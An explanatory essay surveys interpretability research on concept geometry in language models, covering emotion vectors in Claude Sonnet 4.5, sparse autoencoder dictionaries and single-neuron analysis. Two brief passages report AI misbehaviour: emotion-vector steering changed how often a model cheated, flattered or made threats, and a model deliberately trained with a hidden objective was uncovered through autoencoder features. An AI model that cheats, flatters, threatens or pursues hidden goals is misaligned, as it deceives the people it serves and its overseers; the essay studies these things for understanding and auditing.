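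Word2Vec, the older kind of embedding, approximately performs a principal component analysis on this matrix. We can therefore work out the components from the distances alone. Nava and Wyart's fitted curve for a small family tree of organisms is 1.967 · e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps. Take just flower, tree, bird and fish. Each word's entry with itself is a = 1.967. Two words of the same kind, such as bird and fish, are two steps apart, which gives b = 0.166. A plant and an animal are four steps apart, which gives c = 0.014. The components are:

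| Pattern over flower, tree, bird, fish | Formula | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| all alike (1, 1, 1, 1) | a + b + 2c | 2.16 |
| plants against animals (1, 1, −1, −1) | a + b − 2c | 2.11 |
| flower against tree (1, −1, 0, 0) | a − b | 1.80 |
| bird against fish (0, 0, 1, −1) | a − b | 1.80 |

The split between plants and animals is stronger than the finer splits whenever b is greater than c, meaning that words for birds occur near words for fish more often than near words for flowers. Nava and Wyart prove the general result for larger trees, provided that the entries are positive and shrink with distance. They report that Word2Vec embeddings follow the predicted order across many samples from WordNet, and that Gemma-2B's vocabulary vectors follow it strikingly well.

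This is a better test than perpendicularity because random vectors fail it. If unrelated words never occurred together more than chance predicts, b and c would be zero and all four strengths would be equal. However, Nava and Wyart used tidy samples, with trees in which every category splits into exactly two and words that have only one relevant meaning.

They conclude that Gemma needs no special mechanism for hierarchy to develop this geometry, since simple word counts produce it too. I think that is right, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the geometry.

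Answering that requires looking at earlier layers, where whitening the vocabulary doesn't apply. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for those layers that also handles names made of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player". Researchers could add a middle-layer vector for "baseball player" while the model runs and check whether the later layers represent what follows from it, for example that the person probably owns a bat.

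## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic mapped 171 emotion words in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared the result with a map that psychologists had drawn for people. They then steered the model's middle layers with emotion vectors to test whether its choices depend on them.

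Learning emotion concepts would help a model predict human writing, because an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. A model can have the concept of fear without being afraid.

### Russell's circle

The human map describes each emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how activated the person is). In 1980 the psychologist James Russell used these two axes to arrange emotions around a circle, called the circumplex. Excitement is pleasant with high arousal, anger is unpleasant with high arousal, sadness is unpleasant with low arousal, and calm is pleasant with low arousal. Neighbouring emotions on the circle are similar, as neighbouring colours are on Ekman's colour circle.

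The claim that emotions form a circle is stronger than the claim that they vary along two axes, because it also rules out emotions in the middle of the plane, which would be neutral on both axes.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) traces the two axes to 1950s studies of word meaning and notes that psychologists still dispute whether two dimensions are enough. Fear and anger, for example, lie close together on the circle because both are unpleasant and intense, but a frightened person tends to flee and an angry one to attack.

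### Turning stories into vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, or 205,200 stories in all. The topics include a neighbour who wants to put up a fence and a chef who gets a harsh review. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey fear, for example, through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations. Every emotion had the same topics, so differences between topics should cancel out when the emotions are compared.

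The researchers then ran the model on the stories and recorded the residual stream at each layer. For each story, they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If ā_e is the average over all the stories for emotion e, its vector is

v_e = ā_e − (1/171) Σ ā_k

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.

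Other influences remained, so the researchers also ran the model on emotionally neutral texts and found the principal components that account for half of the variance there. They removed these components from each vector, which leaves

v_e − Σ (v_e · pⱼ) pⱼ

where pⱼ is the direction of component j, with length 1.

Here is a made-up example with three emotions and three coordinates, in which the neutral texts vary only in the third coordinate:

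| Emotion | Average activation | Minus the mean, (6, 0, 2) | Neutral component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | (6, 4, 1) | (0, 4, −1) | (0, 4, 0) |
| afraid | (6, −2, 5) | (0, −2, 3) | (0, −2, 0) |
| sad | (6, −2, 0) | (0, −2, −2) | (0, −2, 0) |

The last step makes "afraid" and "sad" identical. This helps if the third coordinate reflects only sentence length and frightening stories happen to have shorter sentences, but it loses information if that coordinate also reflects how intense an emotion is. The step seems to matter little in practice, because the main findings hold without it.

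Vectors derived from stories might reflect a style of storytelling, so the researchers also tested them on other text. In one test, a user mentions taking some amount of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, activation along the "afraid" vector rises and activation along the "calm" vector falls, according to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Only the number differs between versions of the message, so the change in activation must come from what the number means in that sentence.

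### Distances, clusters and axes

Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Words for similar emotions, such as "fear" and "anxiety", have vectors with a high cosine similarity, while joy and sadness have a negative one. In Gemma's whitened vocabulary, joy and sadness were roughly perpendicular. Part of the difference comes from the method, which makes the 171 vectors add up to zero. Some pairs must therefore have negative cosines whatever the model has learned, but which pairs have them is evidence of what it has learned.

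K-means with ten clusters produced groups that are easy to name. One contains joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger and hostility. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. Fifty runs of k-means from different random starts agreed with one another at an average of 0.69 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance. They agreed with Claude's clusters at an average of 0.66, so Gemma's groupings differed from Claude's only slightly more than they differed from one another. Groups for joy, anger and fear kept reappearing, but words such as "bored", "restless" and "infatuated" moved between clusters.

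In Claude, the first principal component accounts for 26 per cent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15 per cent and runs from serene and reflective states to outraged and playful ones. (Some of the paper's figures give 27 and 14 per cent.) More than half of the variance lies outside these two components, so a two-dimensional map omits much of what distinguishes one emotion from another.

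Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two components with ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, using the 45 emotions that appear in both lists. The first component correlates with pleasantness at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. The first therefore accounts for about 66 per cent of the variance in people's pleasantness ratings, and the second for about 44 per cent of the variance in their arousal ratings.

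Representational similarity analysis of 14 layers showed that the layout also stays much the same from the early-middle layers onwards.

### How much comes from the words alone

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the layout surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, applied to the stories or even to the emotion words themselves, might produce something similar. Hollowell tested this idea on Gemma by averaging the input embeddings of the tokens in each story, which involves none of the model's layers:

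| Measure | Averaged input embeddings | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and pleasantness (correlation) | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and arousal (correlation) | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| "Afraid" and "scared" (cosine) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Whole layout compared with layer 31 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Much of the layout therefore comes from the words the stories use. Stories about being afraid and stories about being scared use nearly the same words, so their averages are close together even before the model's layers process them. Arousal, however, is almost absent from the averages and appears only after the layers have combined the words in context.

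The last row also makes stability across layers less impressive. If unprocessed word embeddings already score 0.88 against layer 31, two neighbouring layers are bound to score high. Nobody has published the equivalent baseline for Claude, but it could be similar.

### Valence repeats better than arousal

Gemma 2 27B is a base model, meaning Google trained it to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Its first component still tracks pleasantness, so this part of the map doesn't depend on training a model to play a character like Claude. However, Claude wrote the stories in both studies, so both maps may partly reflect how Claude writes about emotions.

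In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion. They then ran each model on both sets, so that each read the other's stories as well as its own. The table shows the highest correlation at any layer, which is a more generous measure than the correlation at one layer chosen in advance.

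| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence hardly depends on which model wrote the stories, but arousal depends on that more than on which model read them. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, though they didn't check this.

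The two models also differ in where valence appears. In Apertus-8B it is missing from the first half of the layers and strong later. In Gemma-4-E4B it is strong early, then drops sharply around layer 18. The distances between emotions barely change there, so valence can evidently stop being the main axis without much change in the overall layout.

Hollowell obtained an arousal correlation of 0.67, almost exactly Claude's figure, but does not count it as a successful replication. The correlation is stable only from layer 27, and it weakens with fewer emotions, falling to a median of 0.43 across random sets of 27. A likely reason is that the second and third components hold similar amounts of variance (13.4 and 11.6 per cent), so a small change in the data can rotate them into each other and neither has a fixed meaning. At layer 31, the best combination of the two correlates with arousal at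 0.75, which suggests that the model has the information but that it doesn't reliably lie along one component.

### Do the emotions form a circle?

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Sun, Yan and colleagues looked for Russell's circle in Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They used a public collection of texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions, rather than generated stories. To get the vector for an emotion, they averaged the model's state at the last token of texts labelled with that emotion and subtracted the average for neutral texts.

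In Llama, a single component again correlated strongly with valence, at up to 0.89, but no component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. This fits Hollowell's result for small sets of emotions. The researchers therefore used ridge regression to find the combination of components that best predicted the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words. The correlations rose to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, although a regression on several components has considerable freedom to fit 27 points.

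A stricter test used people's ratings of 44,728 English words that had been left out of the fit. The words' positions correlated with the ratings at 0.71 on the valence axis but only 0.23 on the arousal axis. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word does not specify.

The emotions seem to lie in a ring on the plane of the two axes. To measure this, the researchers fitted a circle and divided the average distance of the emotions from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring would give an infinite ratio. They reported ratios of 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for the smaller Qwen model and 2.76 for the larger one.

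These numbers need a baseline. Suppose the emotions filled a disc of radius R evenly, with no hole in the middle. The average distance from the centre would be 2R/3 and the standard deviation R/√18, so the ratio would be

(2/3) · √18 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

The larger Qwen model scores slightly below this, and the smaller one only slightly above it. The emotion concepts in Llama appear to form a circle, but in the Qwen models the evidence is stronger for the two axes than for the circle.

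### Steering the model's stated preferences

To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings. They showed the model every pair in both orders, asked which activity it would prefer, and compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B".

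From these 4,032 comparisons they gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. On the usual chess scale, an activity rated D points above another should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, putting data into tables 1,374 and defrauding the elderly 583.

The researchers next measured the emotion vectors' activations while the model read each activity. Activation along the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's score, and activation along the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. These correlations alone don't show that the vectors affect the model's choices, since pleasant activities would both activate "blissful" and win comparisons anyway.

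For the steering test, the researchers added an emotion vector in the middle layers at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the chess scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons against a rival would win 77 per cent of them when steered with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

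They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector's activation had correlated with preference before steering, the more steering with it shifted preference in the same direction (r = 0.85). This pattern is better evidence than one large effect, because steering that merely disrupted the model would not match the earlier correlations so closely.

The result mostly tests valence, though. The same pattern would appear if all 35 vectors affected preferences only through a shared pleasant–unpleasant direction, so it doesn't show that the model uses arousal, or the differences between clusters, when it chooses. Researchers could check this by removing the valence component from each vector and steering with the rest.

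It's also unclear what adding the vectors changes. The researchers scaled them to half the average length of the residual stream and added them while the model was reading a description of an activity. A "hostile" vector that strong might make the activity itself look hostile, so that the model avoids it for the same reason it avoids fraud. The model would still be using the concept, but to interpret the activity rather than to register a reaction to it.

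In Anthropic's tests, steering with emotion vectors also changed how often the model cheated, flattered or made threats. These changes did not depend only on whether the emotion was pleasant.

Sun and colleagues tested the two axes separately by steering Llama while it answered 130 neutral prompts, then scoring the text with an automatic rater on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering up the valence axis raised valence by 0.75, and steering down lowered it by 0.73. Steering up the arousal axis raised arousal by 0.50 and hardly affected valence, while steering down lowered arousal by only 0.16. Steering towards pleasantness also raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as steering up the arousal axis. The researchers attribute this to language, since people also tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones.

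Researchers can also find concept vectors with classifiers instead of averages, and for concepts other than emotions. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (*Science*, 2026), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extracted vectors for 512 concepts, including moods, fears and places. For each concept, they trained a classifier to recognise it in a model's activations, then took the direction to which the classifier was most sensitive. Adding that direction to the activations steered the model's output.

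### The emotion at one point in the text

The emotion vectors seem to reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text that Claude is reading or about to write, rather than Claude's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a sensible reply, such as a cheerful message about ignoring chest pains. Activations at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated with those at the last token before the reply (r = 0.11), but activations at that last token predicted those during the reply well (r = 0.87).

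The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character has an emotion but may hide it or talk about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, where chance would be 7 per cent. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that this method misses. The model can also use attention to earlier tokens to retrieve how someone felt when that is relevant.

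The researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party. The two vectors for the same emotion are nearly perpendicular, but the distances among emotions are about the same within each set, so the model seems to represent the same arrangement of emotions twice. Neither set is specific to Claude, because the same vectors appear when the speakers are two unnamed people.

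The vectors also pick out emotional passages more precisely than single words. Hollowell ran Gemma's vectors over 47,274 documents and found the token that activated each vector most. For 53 per cent of the emotions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66 per cent), so the emotion vectors do respond more to words with content, and the passages around their peaks were usually emotional. But a researcher who looked only at the top token would often misread the vector.

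Anthropic calls the patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, but stresses that none of this shows whether a model feels anything. Unlike these patterns, human emotions involve the body and usually outlast the sentence that provoked them. The resemblance to Russell's map doesn't help show whether a model has feelings, because averaging the word embeddings of many stories already reproduces part of the map.

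## Dictionaries of learned features in Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma

The 171 emotions in Claude and the WordNet categories in Gemma came from lists that people wrote. Researchers who start from such a list can't find a concept that isn't on it. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to describe the activations of the first. It produces its own list, which can have millions of entries.

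### More concepts than neurons

A network's neurons, the individual units that do its calculations, are the simplest place to look for its concepts, but many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, Google's image-recognition network from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts. Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network reads each concept by taking the dot product of its direction with the current state.

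| Concept | Angle | Reading for "dog" alone | Reading for "dog" and "heart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| apple | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| heart | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| chair | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| rain | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only "dog" is present, the network can get the right answer by ignoring readings below 0.4. But when "dog" and "heart" are both present, the strongest reading is for "apple", which is absent. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are active at once. For language, this seems a fair assumption, because most sentences have nothing to do with most concepts.

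### Recovering the directions

If a network's state is a sum of a few overlapping directions, a researcher has to work out the directions from many such sums. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each feature:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

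The directions dᵢ form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has coordinates. During training, a computer adjusts the directions, the weights wᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ very long. The embedding of everyday objects used a similar penalty and also allowed no negative values.

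A made-up dictionary has three entries: "bird" at (1, 0), "pink" at (0, 1) and "flamingo" at (0.6, 0.8). The model's state is (1.2, 1.6), λ is 0.4 and c is zero.

| Decomposition | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 bird + 1.6 pink | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 bird + 1.4 pink | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 2.0 flamingo | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.8 flamingo | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Both "1.2 bird + 1.6 pink" and "2.0 flamingo" rebuild the state perfectly, but the penalty is smaller for the single entry. The penalty also shifts the best value for "flamingo" from 2.0 down to 1.8, because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

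### The 2024 map of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known dictionary is now mainly of historical interest. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Earlier work had used much smaller models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
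|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

A feature counts as dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens. In all three dictionaries, on average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

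The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them most. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, another to neuroscience and a third to errors in computer code. The code-error feature activated on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

The team then had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well about 1,000 activating texts for each of four features matched that feature's label. Strong activations nearly always matched, but weak ones matched less well. The researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret. For a fairer sample, they took 100 random features and 100 random neurons, had Claude 3 Opus write an explanation of each, and tested how well the explanation predicted new activations. Explanations of features predicted significantly better on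 average than explanations of neurons. Most features were also not copies of neurons, since 82 per cent of those checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

The cosine similarity between two features' directions measures how close the features are. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Vaccines and specific diseases form their own clusters around an immunology feature, and legal immunity is well apart from them.

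As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones that point in similar directions, as the San Francisco feature did. Larger dictionaries also contain new concepts. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept's chance of having its own feature passed 50 per cent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The model may still represent the others through combinations of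 features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Testing the features by changing them

When the researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. However, a change this large could have effects that the feature never has in ordinary use.

A feature that activates on functions that add numbers gives more specific evidence. The researchers fixed this feature at five times its maximum activation and asked Claude for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and said the function returned a sum.

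The best test turns off features that are already active, which keeps the model closer to its normal state. Claude is given a text in which John says he wants to be alone, and has to continue "John feels" with "sad" or "happy". Setting features to zero one at a time showed that two mattered most for "sad", one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The most active features included the one for wanting to be alone, but also less useful ones, such as one for the word "alone". How strongly a feature activates is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's answer depends on it.

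### Parallelograms, groups and the whole cloud

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looked for structure at three scales in a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-2b.

At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms like the one formed by "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". If the step from country to capital is the same for every country, then Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern should form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the steps differ only in length. The researchers computed the differences between pairs of features and used k-means to find recurring steps, but found mostly noise.

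To see why, they examined Gemma's own activations, instead of the dictionary, on pairs of words with known relations. In the earliest layer, the main difference between the words in a pair was their length. Suppose one coordinate is the number of letters and another is 0 for countries and 2 for capitals. The step from Austria to Vienna is then (−1, 2) and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (−7, 2). The cosine between these steps is only 0.68, but without the first coordinate they are identical.

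Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which labelled groups differ most compared with the spread inside each group. The parallelograms became much clearer, but this is still the weakest of the three results. The method uses the labels to choose the directions, and with thousands of coordinates it could make even random groups look tidy. The researchers give no baseline with shuffled relations and no test on pairs left out of the fit. They also present the parallelograms in the abstract as part of the structure of the features, although they did the clean-up on activations.

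At the middle scale they asked whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features fired in each block of 256 tokens. To measure how often two features fire together, they used several scores, of which the phi coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no variables) worked best. If two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks and share 60 of them, it is

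φ = (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / (100 × 900) = 0.56

If they share only 10 blocks, as chance would predict, φ is 0.

Li and colleagues grouped the features first by these scores alone, then by the cosine similarity of their directions alone. The two groupings matched better than chance. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

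As a baseline, they shuffled the labels of the cosine groups, and the real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled results. In a second test, a classifier that predicted a feature's group from its direction scored 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions. These figures rule out luck but don't measure the strength of the relation. With 16,000 features, chance agreement hardly varies, so even a weak relation would be many standard deviations above it. The baselines are also easy to beat because code and English contain different tokens. A dictionary from an untrained copy of Gemma would show how much of the grouping comes from the tokens alone.

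At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the shape of the whole cloud of features, using the variance along each of its 100 largest principal components. The variances fall off roughly as a power law, whereas they would be nearly equal if the feature directions came from a round Gaussian cloud. At layer 12, the variance of component k is roughly proportional to k^(−0.47), so the hundredth component has about 11 per cent of the variance of the first. At layers 0 and 24, where the exponents are −0.24 and −0.25, it has about a third.

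The researchers suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions. Comparing the features with a round cloud is another weak test, but the features' variances also fall off more steeply than those of the activations, which is stronger evidence. The clustering result is less clear, because the researchers define their measure so that a higher value means more clustering, then describe the middle layers as both strongly clustered and low on the measure. The printed formula for the baseline also omits the factor of ½ needed for the entropy of a Gaussian. They acknowledge that they haven't explained why any of the structure forms.

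### Is there a right dictionary?

Splitting already makes it unclear which dictionary describes the model, the one with a single San Francisco feature or the one with eleven. The features found also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights. When each dictionary had about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent appeared in both. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that early optimism faded partly because teams that mapped the same model disagreed.

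Some researchers reply that better training can make dictionaries more consistent. A 2025 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reported an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features from different training runs of the same design. Others accept that no dictionary is uniquely right. Li and colleagues point out that biologists study both single neurons and whole brain regions, and that groups of features can be worth studying too. Researchers who take this view can reasonably defend the dictionary as a tool, but they give up the claim that each entry is one of the model's own basic concepts.

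A second problem, absorption, follows from the sparsity penalty. In the example above, the penalty is lowest when a flamingo activates "flamingo" and leaves "bird" at zero. Anyone who used the "bird" feature to find birds would get robins and sparrows but miss flamingos. David Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in real dictionaries in 2024. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" failed to activate on certain words beginning with S, because a feature for the word itself activated instead. The information is not lost, since the direction for "flamingo" still overlaps with the one for "bird", but the "bird" feature detects fewer birds than its label suggests.

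Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both splitting and absorption as mismatches between the set of items that people count as examples of a concept, such as "bird", and the set of items that activate a feature. They show that the feature that best matches a concept can itself be a better match for a different concept. For example, the best available feature for "bird" might activate only on garden birds, so its best label would be "garden bird".

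Dictionaries can also split a single concept across many features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that they represent a concept that lies along a curve, such as the days of the week, with many features that each cover a short stretch of the curve and partly repeat one another.

### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, automated labelling rated the features about as readable as those from trained models. This is possible because an untrained transformer still carries each token's own list of numbers in its residual stream, so a feature can respond consistently to the word "bridge" even though the network has learned nothing about bridges.

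Readability alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. But the result doesn't explain everything in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active one on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Greek, Russian and several other languages, which share hardly any tokens. It also responded to pictures, though the autoencoder had trained only on text. An untrained model can't multiply or add, so none of its features could change a calculation from multiplication to addition.

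A feature's label can still be narrower than the range of text that activates it. Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that could activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no obvious connection. A test that starts from a feature's strongest activations would miss this. Templeton and colleagues measured how often the concept was present when a feature was active, but had no rigorous way to measure how often the feature was active when the concept was present. A bridge feature could therefore score perfectly on their measure even if it activated on only one bridge in ten.

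In practical tasks, dictionaries have often done worse than simpler methods, such as a classifier trained on labelled examples. Dictionaries seem more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. One team found it quickly by checking which features became active when the model received prompts designed to bring out worrying behaviour.

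### Back to single neurons

Neurons don't depend on a second round of training, so they are the same for everyone who studies a model. In 2026, researchers in two lines of work argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, counted how many units a model needs for a task. Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They kept the units that seemed most important, replaced every other unit of the same kind with its average value, and measured the gap m between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs:

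faithfulness = (m with the kept units − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none)

If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with every unit averaged, and 4.8 with all but the kept units averaged, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. The researchers also averaged only the kept units and left the rest unchanged, which should destroy the ability.

About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and about as many autoencoder features were needed. Features had done better in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of the whole feed-forward step. Arora and colleagues instead used the values of the neurons inside that step, before it mixes them together, which cut the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. A better way to estimate each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap between neurons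 and features.

This is compatible with the finding that random features in Claude 3 Sonnet were easier to interpret than random neurons. A small set of units can carry out a task even if none of them has a clear meaning, and choosing between "is" and "are" is a simple task. In a harder task, where the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, the researchers found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps. Changing those neurons changed the answer.

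Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, made a bolder claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He had helped write the 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times (2026), it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He later clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape (Head Topics, *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, 2026).

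Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones. One language-model neuron detects "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes long extracts from the essay, including a description of a neuron that responded to "pr", some Bengali text and strings of apparently random characters. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they were words with "pr".

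His figures come from preliminary audits. In 2023 he and his colleagues could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, his estimate is roughly 90 per cent, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and he can't yet explain 2 to 4 per cent.

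Mowshowitz warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a direct comparison, because the models and the standards both differ. The definition of "one main meaning" matters far more than sampling error, which is about 4 percentage points either way for 500 neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). With a loose enough definition, people can find something in common between almost any two things. A stricter test would fix each neuron's description first, then use it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs, including some chosen to make the prediction fail.

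Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture, since a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role in combination with other neurons. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, superposition could remain in the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons write to a stream with only 1,600 coordinates, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular. Cammarata's evidence challenges superposition as an explanation for confusing neurons, but autoencoders would still be useful on the residual stream.

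### Concepts that a model is ready to express

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a different unit, the concept that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures an activation's effect on what the model eventually writes and averages this over many contexts, as Bownds explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). The lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.

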